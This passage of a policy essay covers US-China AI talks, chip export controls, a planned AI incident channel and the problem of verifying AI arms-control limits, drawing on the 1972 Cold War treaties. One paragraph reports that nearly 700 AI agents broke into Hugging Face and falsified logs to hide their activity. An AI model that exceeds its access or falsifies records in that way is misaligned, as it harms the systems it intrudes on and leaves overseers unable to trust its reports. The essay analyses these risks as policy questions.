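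Amodei wants to lengthen the lead in the meantime. Around the start of December he asked Congress to pass three measures on chips as part of the annual defence bill, according to *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01. The first would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and let Congress reject export licences. The second would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. The third is the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

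Amodei's reasoning is the same as McGuire's, that a country further ahead has more room to slow down. But he wants China to cooperate on pace while the United States tightens its limits on what China can build. Chinese leaders could fairly ask whether they were being invited to slow down or prevented from advancing. Amodei's supporters could answer that China has more reason to negotiate when it can't simply catch up, which is roughly Bessent's view too. Nobody has shown whether tighter limits would make China more or less willing to cooperate.

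DonanımHaber reports that Chinese experts at the Hong Kong forum rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown but favoured working with the United States on safety. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory and sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes first. He would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted AI to have safety standards and compulsory incident reporting, as civil aviation does.

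They are advisers, not the government, but their views match the results of the seven-country experiment, in which Chinese respondents wanted AI regulated but showed little preference for safety over innovation. An agreement about accidents seems much closer to being reached than one about how fast to develop AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have mostly talked about accidents. In September 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led a first exchange on AI during trade talks. China's state news agency called the discussion "candid, in-depth and constructive" in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

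Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey of practitioners, point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

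Both sides then described what they wanted next. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for a shared definition of major risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, consequences for a government that fails to report, and a bigger role for other countries. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri went further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

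Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go beyond Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

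It is hard to say how much this understanding matters. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. In China's own account, Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the account names no limits on military systems. It is also unclear what human involvement means. A commander might be able to approve a whole operation or might have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. If approving the whole operation is enough, an army could keep the promise of human involvement and still let software choose hundreds of targets.

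The governments set the dialogue's next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It isn't clear whether the round went ahead or what it produced. HK01's review of the relationship a few days later covers tariffs, chip rules and an American warning about doing business in China, but mentions no result from the dialogue. The autumn's known results are therefore a plan for an incident channel and a spoken understanding about military decisions.

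McGuire thinks September's modest outcome may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but he calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The United States may therefore be confident enough to negotiate at a time when China is not.

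Still, the talks have survived new chip restrictions, which the United States announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi went ahead with the meeting and greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports an economist's view that Beijing sees its relationship with Trump as the best way to stop further controls. If so, the dialogue may depend on two men who want calm for their own reasons, and Trump leaves office in January 2029.

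### What would the incident channel do?

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States. As Xiao warns, AI would leave them little time to find out whether it was deliberate. If the two countries had a channel, an American official could call and explain.

To learn of serious incidents, each government would need to make its own AI companies report them, says Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that news of anything affecting the control of nuclear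 weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

The Chinese side also has to believe the call, since a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. Records of what the agent did could help, but when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Convincing a rival might then require showing it how a company's systems work, but Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on protecting sensitive information. Xiao suggests joint exercises in which both sides practise with an invented failure, which would let officials find these problems before a real failure happens.

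A channel like this doesn't require either country to give up any of its lead, which is probably why they could agree on it. It makes an accidental war less likely but does nothing to limit a deliberate race.

### Counting chips and checking software

An agreement to limit AI itself would need verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. How hard that is depends on what they promise:

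| Promise | What inspectors would have to detect | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Own no more than a fixed number of advanced chips | Chip production, shipments and undeclared data centres | Hard, but possible in principle |
| Train no model above a certain size | What the chips in each data centre are doing, and for how long | Harder, because it requires access to the data centre |
| Don't let AI automate AI research | Whether people or AI systems are doing the work inside a company | Very hard without staff on site |
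| Keep humans in charge of major military decisions | How secret command systems work in a crisis | Close to impossible from outside |

Trump and Xi have reportedly promised to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor that promise (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Chips are easier to count than algorithms because they are physical objects. Very few factories can make the best chips, and running large numbers of them takes buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. An algorithm is a method, so a researcher can carry it in their head, and a company can copy it to another country in seconds and still have the original.

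Even chips can be moved or used remotely. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October that American chips will provide about 65% of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, and that nearly half of that share will come from chips rented abroad. On those figures, inspections inside China would miss roughly 30% of the country's AI computing power. The location checks that Amodei wants for export controls could also help to verify an agreement, if China accepted them.

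Export controls may make it harder to count China's chips in the long run. American officials can ask Nvidia how many chips it sold but can't ask a Chinese chipmaker, so the United States will know less about how many chips China has as China relies more on its own.

A limit on chips also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose better methods halve the number of chips needed for a given model every year. After three years, a country that keeps to a limit of 100,000 chips could do as much with them as it could with 800,000 today. The limit would have to fall to 12,500 over that time to keep capabilities at today's level. Negotiators would have to keep lowering it, based on research that each side would rather keep secret.

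### Wouldn't a rival cheat?

Opponents of an agreement expect the rival to sign, let the leading country slow down, and continue its own AI work in secret. The rival could also use the talks to catch up, since discussing how to test advanced models can reveal what those models can do. Trump has said he doesn't want to share America's lead with China. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

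The possibility of cheating is a serious objection, but an agreement only has to reveal cheating before it changes who is ahead, not prevent all of it. If the leader is six months ahead and inspectors would take a year to find a secret project, the cheater could win. If inspectors would find it in two months, the leader still has time to respond, provided its own developers can get back to full speed. Inspection therefore has to be much better when the race is close than when one side is far ahead.

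Adversaries have managed something like this before. Xiao cites the hotlines and arms control of the Cold War in general. For example, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow in May 1972, while their countries were supporting opposite sides in the Vietnam War. One agreement limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each site. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

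Several conditions made this possible. Satellites could count silos from space, so neither country had to admit inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide things from them. Each could already destroy the other, so a few secret missiles wouldn't have changed much. Both also feared an expensive contest in which one side's defences led the other to build more missiles to get through them. And they set up a permanent commission where either could complain.

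The Soviet Union did violate the treaty on missile defences, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. The United States discovered the radar in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The radar hadn't altered the balance of power.

The agreements' bigger weakness was that they limited launchers, which satellites could detect, but not the number of warheads hidden inside each missile. Both countries could add warheads without cheating, and they did, so the total kept rising. A limit on chips that ignored algorithms could fail in the same way.

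AI meets some of these conditions poorly. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but they can't show what it is computing. If a small lead in AI could become decisive, a small amount of cheating would matter far more than a few extra missiles did in 1972. People who believe a small lead could be decisive therefore have the most to gain from an agreement, but also the most reason to doubt it. The Cold War case is fairly encouraging for people who think AI will spread gradually, like electricity, though they also have less to fear from the race.

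### What each answer asks people to accept

Deterrence would require officials to give up on winning. If MAIM worked, no country could achieve the "global dominance" that the White House has set as its goal, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. An American president would have to treat Chinese sabotage of an American AI project as part of the system, and respond mildly enough to avoid a war. Congress would be unlikely to welcome that. The public would have to accept that its country's best AI projects stay exposed to attack, and that a wrong guess about one data centre could kill people.

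An agreement would require officials to hold back while they are ahead and to defend that choice against accusations of weakness. They might have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The public would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits and tolerate a rival that probably cheats a little.

Security practitioners and the public seem more open to the agreement, at least in principle. Most practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey wanted arms control for AI weapons, even though they rated international coordination last among ways of preventing a catastrophe. A majority of voters supported shared safety standards after hearing that adversaries might ignore them. But pollsters did not mention inspectors, which made the standards easier to support, and they have rarely asked whether people would tolerate foreign sabotage for the sake of stability.

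The two answers can also be combined. A country is less likely to cheat on an agreement if it expects sabotage when caught, and less likely to sabotage a harmless project if inspectors have visited it. Each country would still have to decide how much of its lead to give up. The threat of sabotage is also unlikely to reduce the enmity that leads teams in the race model to cut corners.
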